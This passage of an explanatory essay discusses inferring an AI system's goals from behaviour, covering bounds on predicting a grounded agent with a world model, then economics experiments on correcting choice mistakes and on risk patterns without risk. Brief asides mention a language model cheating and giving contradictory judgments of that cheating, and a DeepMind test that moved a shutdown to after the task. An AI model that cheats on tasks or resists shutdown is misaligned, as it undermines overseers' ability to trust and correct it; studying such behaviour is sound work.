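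If an observer knew what a system does in every situation, all four explanations of the mouse would make the same predictions, so choosing between them would be unnecessary. The choice matters when somebody wants to change the system or help it. Correcting the mouse program's sense of direction would send it to the cheese if the last row of the table is correct, but would be useless if its goal is to move right. Real testers also see only a small part of a system's behaviour and have to extrapolate, which already requires some assumption about goals and planning. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, could settle the rest. Testers can therefore still make diagnoses despite the result, but they should state the assumption behind each one.

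### Predicting a system that has a world model

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make much stronger assumptions and calculate how far these narrow the possibilities. They assume that an AI system behaves as if it has a world model, meaning a model of cause and effect, and makes the decision that is best according to that model. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. Finally, they assume that the observer can measure the outcome the system is trying to achieve.

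The observer then wants to know what the system will do after a change that fixes some feature of the environment at the value $z$. For two decisions $d$ and $d^*$, let $\Delta$ be how much better the system expects $d$ to turn out. In the simplest case the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so $\Delta$ lies between −1 and 1. Its lowest possible value is

$$\Delta_{\min} = P_d(z, Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}0) - 1$$

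Here $P_d(z, Y{=}1)$ is the share of cases that already had the value $z$ and succeeded under decision $d$, and $P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}0)$ is the share that already had $z$ and failed under $d^*$. The observer has data on cases that already had $z$. For all other cases, the formula uses the worst case for $d$, in which $d$ always fails and $d^*$ always succeeds. If the result is still above zero, the system must prefer $d$, and the observer can rule out $d^*$.

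In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In its training environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The hospital then extends the system to patients who take a second drug, which brings them all to that level. The lowest possible value of treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 is $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$, and the lowest for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is −0.8. Neither is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though treatment 1 seems the obvious choice.

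Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the existing data perfectly, and the system might have learned either. In one, treatment 1 would help 80% of patients on the drug and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%.

The prediction improves as the new situation becomes more familiar. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure level, with the same success rates, treatment 1's advantage would be at least $0.9 + 0.45 - 1 = 0.35$, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. If the value $z$ never occurred in the observed environment, the formula gives −1, and the observer learns nothing. A cat with elephant skin is close to this case. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the system is told only that something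 has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule anything out from its earlier behaviour.

Watching a grounded system in several environments narrows the bounds, unlike in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, because Bellot and colleagues assume a competent planner and a measurable goal. When they weaken the second assumption, the bounds widen. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good. The lowest values then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If its notion of health might be unrelated to the measured outcome, both fall to −1. So the bounds are least useful when a tester suspects a wrong goal that nobody has identified.

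They also leave out most breakdowns. Bellot and colleagues can allow for a system whose world model is slightly inaccurate or that overlooks small differences between options. But a system whose abilities have failed may not choose the option that is best according to its model.

### Letting people correct their own choices

Economists face the same problem with people. They traditionally infer what people want from what they choose, hence the term "revealed preference". In an article from Caltech, the economist Kirby Nielsen gives the example of a shopper who picks apples instead of oranges. Economists would normally infer that the shopper prefers apples, and calling the choice a mistake would sound odd. But people regularly make choices that break basic rules of consistency, and economists disagree about whether those choices are intentional.

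In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted to follow each of six rules for choosing between lotteries. One was transitivity, which says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants could let a rule make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted each rule. To test whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each one, such as choosing C over A in the same situation. Only about 10% accepted these.

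Participants then made 33 lottery choices designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it was.

The researchers later repeated the experiment online with 500 people and a single main rule, independence. Under this rule, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. The table shows what people did about the conflicts, leaving out a few mixed responses.

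| Rule in conflict with the choices | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes that people corrected once they saw them. The opposite rules help check this, because few people have a good reason to change their choices to fit a senseless rule. In the laboratory, people did so only 20% of the time, so a habit of obeying rules probably doesn't explain most of the 47%. Online, people changed their choices equally often for the sensible rule and its opposite, which gives no evidence that they were correcting mistakes, although inattention may have hidden a real difference.

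The design assumes that a revised choice reflects a person's preferences better than the original. Nielsen and Rehbeck defend this by arguing that people have more information when they revise. But a revision is also behaviour, and treating it as the true preference is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Some people may revise just because they like to look consistent. In the online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If people revised only because they saw their error, the more careful reasoners should have been at least as likely to change their choices.

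The method also works only on a system that can endorse a rule and reconsider, and an image classifier can do neither. We can ask a language model whether it endorses a rule, but Kimi K2 Thinking gave contradictory judgments of its own cheating, which shows how much the answer can depend on the question's wording.

### Taking the risk out of a risky choice

Researchers can also remove the supposed motive and see whether the behaviour remains, as Google DeepMind did when it moved the shutdown to after the task. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) applied this approach to attitudes to risk. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning money and undervalue large ones, and they do the reverse with losses, which economists call the fourfold pattern. People also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains (loss aversion). Prospect theory, the best-known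 psychological account of risky choice, describes both tendencies.

Oprea described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. Under the lottery rule, the participant received the contents of one box picked at random. Under the "mirror" rule, the participant received the average of all the boxes, which in this case was a certain $22.50. To measure how much participants valued each lottery or mirror, Oprea had them choose repeatedly between it and a simple sum of money that rose in steps of $1. Valuing this mirror at anything other than $22.50 can only lose money, and no attitude to risk could justify doing so.

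In the main experiment, with 184 people, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly with mirrors tended to do so with lotteries too (a correlation of 0.62). By Oprea's classification, 82% of participants showed the patterns without risk, and 14% showed them only when there was risk. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes, which people make because both lotteries and mirrors are hard to value. This conclusion assumes that people understood that mirrors carry no risk, and that the same pattern has the same cause in both tasks.

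The research blog Data Colada disputed the first assumption. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. Participants also gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, more often than in earlier studies (21% compared with about 3%).

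Random answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. The correct value of a mirror with ten $25 boxes is $2.50, near the bottom of the scale, so most wrong answers are too high. With 90 such boxes, the correct value is $22.50 and most wrong answers are too low. If a fifth of people answered at random, averaging $12.50, and everyone else answered correctly, the average valuations would be $4.50 and $20.50. This shift towards the middle of the scale resembles a classifier falling back on its default output.

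In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that their errors fell sharply as they went along. Among those who made no errors, average valuations of mirrors still showed both patterns, and the correlation with lotteries remained. About three quarters of the wrong valuations were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

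These replies show that the result does not come only from people who failed the questions, but they don't rule out random answering. Stray answers shift averages more than they shift medians. For the mirror worth $2.50, about nine tenths of the scale lies above the correct value, so random answers would also err mostly in the predicted direction. Careless people are probably careless with both tasks, which could explain some of the correlation. A choice between two options is a better test, because random answers then pull the results towards an even split rather than the fourfold pattern. Studies of that kind have disagreed so far. One follow-up found nearly identical choices for lotteries and mirrors, while another found large differences.

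Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested this type of design in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They studied different patterns from Oprea's, including people's reluctance to take even small risks. They listed six reasons why people might behave the same way with and without risk, only three of which imply that the risky choices are mistakes. For example, people might make the same calculation errors in both tasks, in which case their risky choices would be mistakes. They might also misread the riskless task as a risky one, which would reveal nothing wrong with their risky choices.

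To separate these explanations, Bernheim and colleagues had people fill in a table of the possible payments for each option, and in one experiment they added a prominent reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. When people understood the tasks, the patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones. Confusion was therefore the main reason the patterns had matched across the two kinds of task. Some people may also have relied on their feelings about risk to avoid arithmetic, or distrusted their own sums, but neither would mean their risky choices were mistakes.

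They also found that people's confidence in a choice is a poor guide to whether it was a mistake. When people were less than fully confident in a risky choice, the most common reason they gave was that the chosen option was risky. The top-rated reason implied that the person might have chosen badly in only 22% of these choices.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show the same patterns but rejects Oprea's inference. Prospect theory's founders considered the patterns irrational and traced them to general features of perception, so finding them without risk supports the theory. Much of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it only for what would be best for a person by that person's own standards, while economists usually mean whatever the person's choices reveal, sensible or not.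 In the second sense, a risky choice can reveal a preference even if the same bias affects choices without risk.
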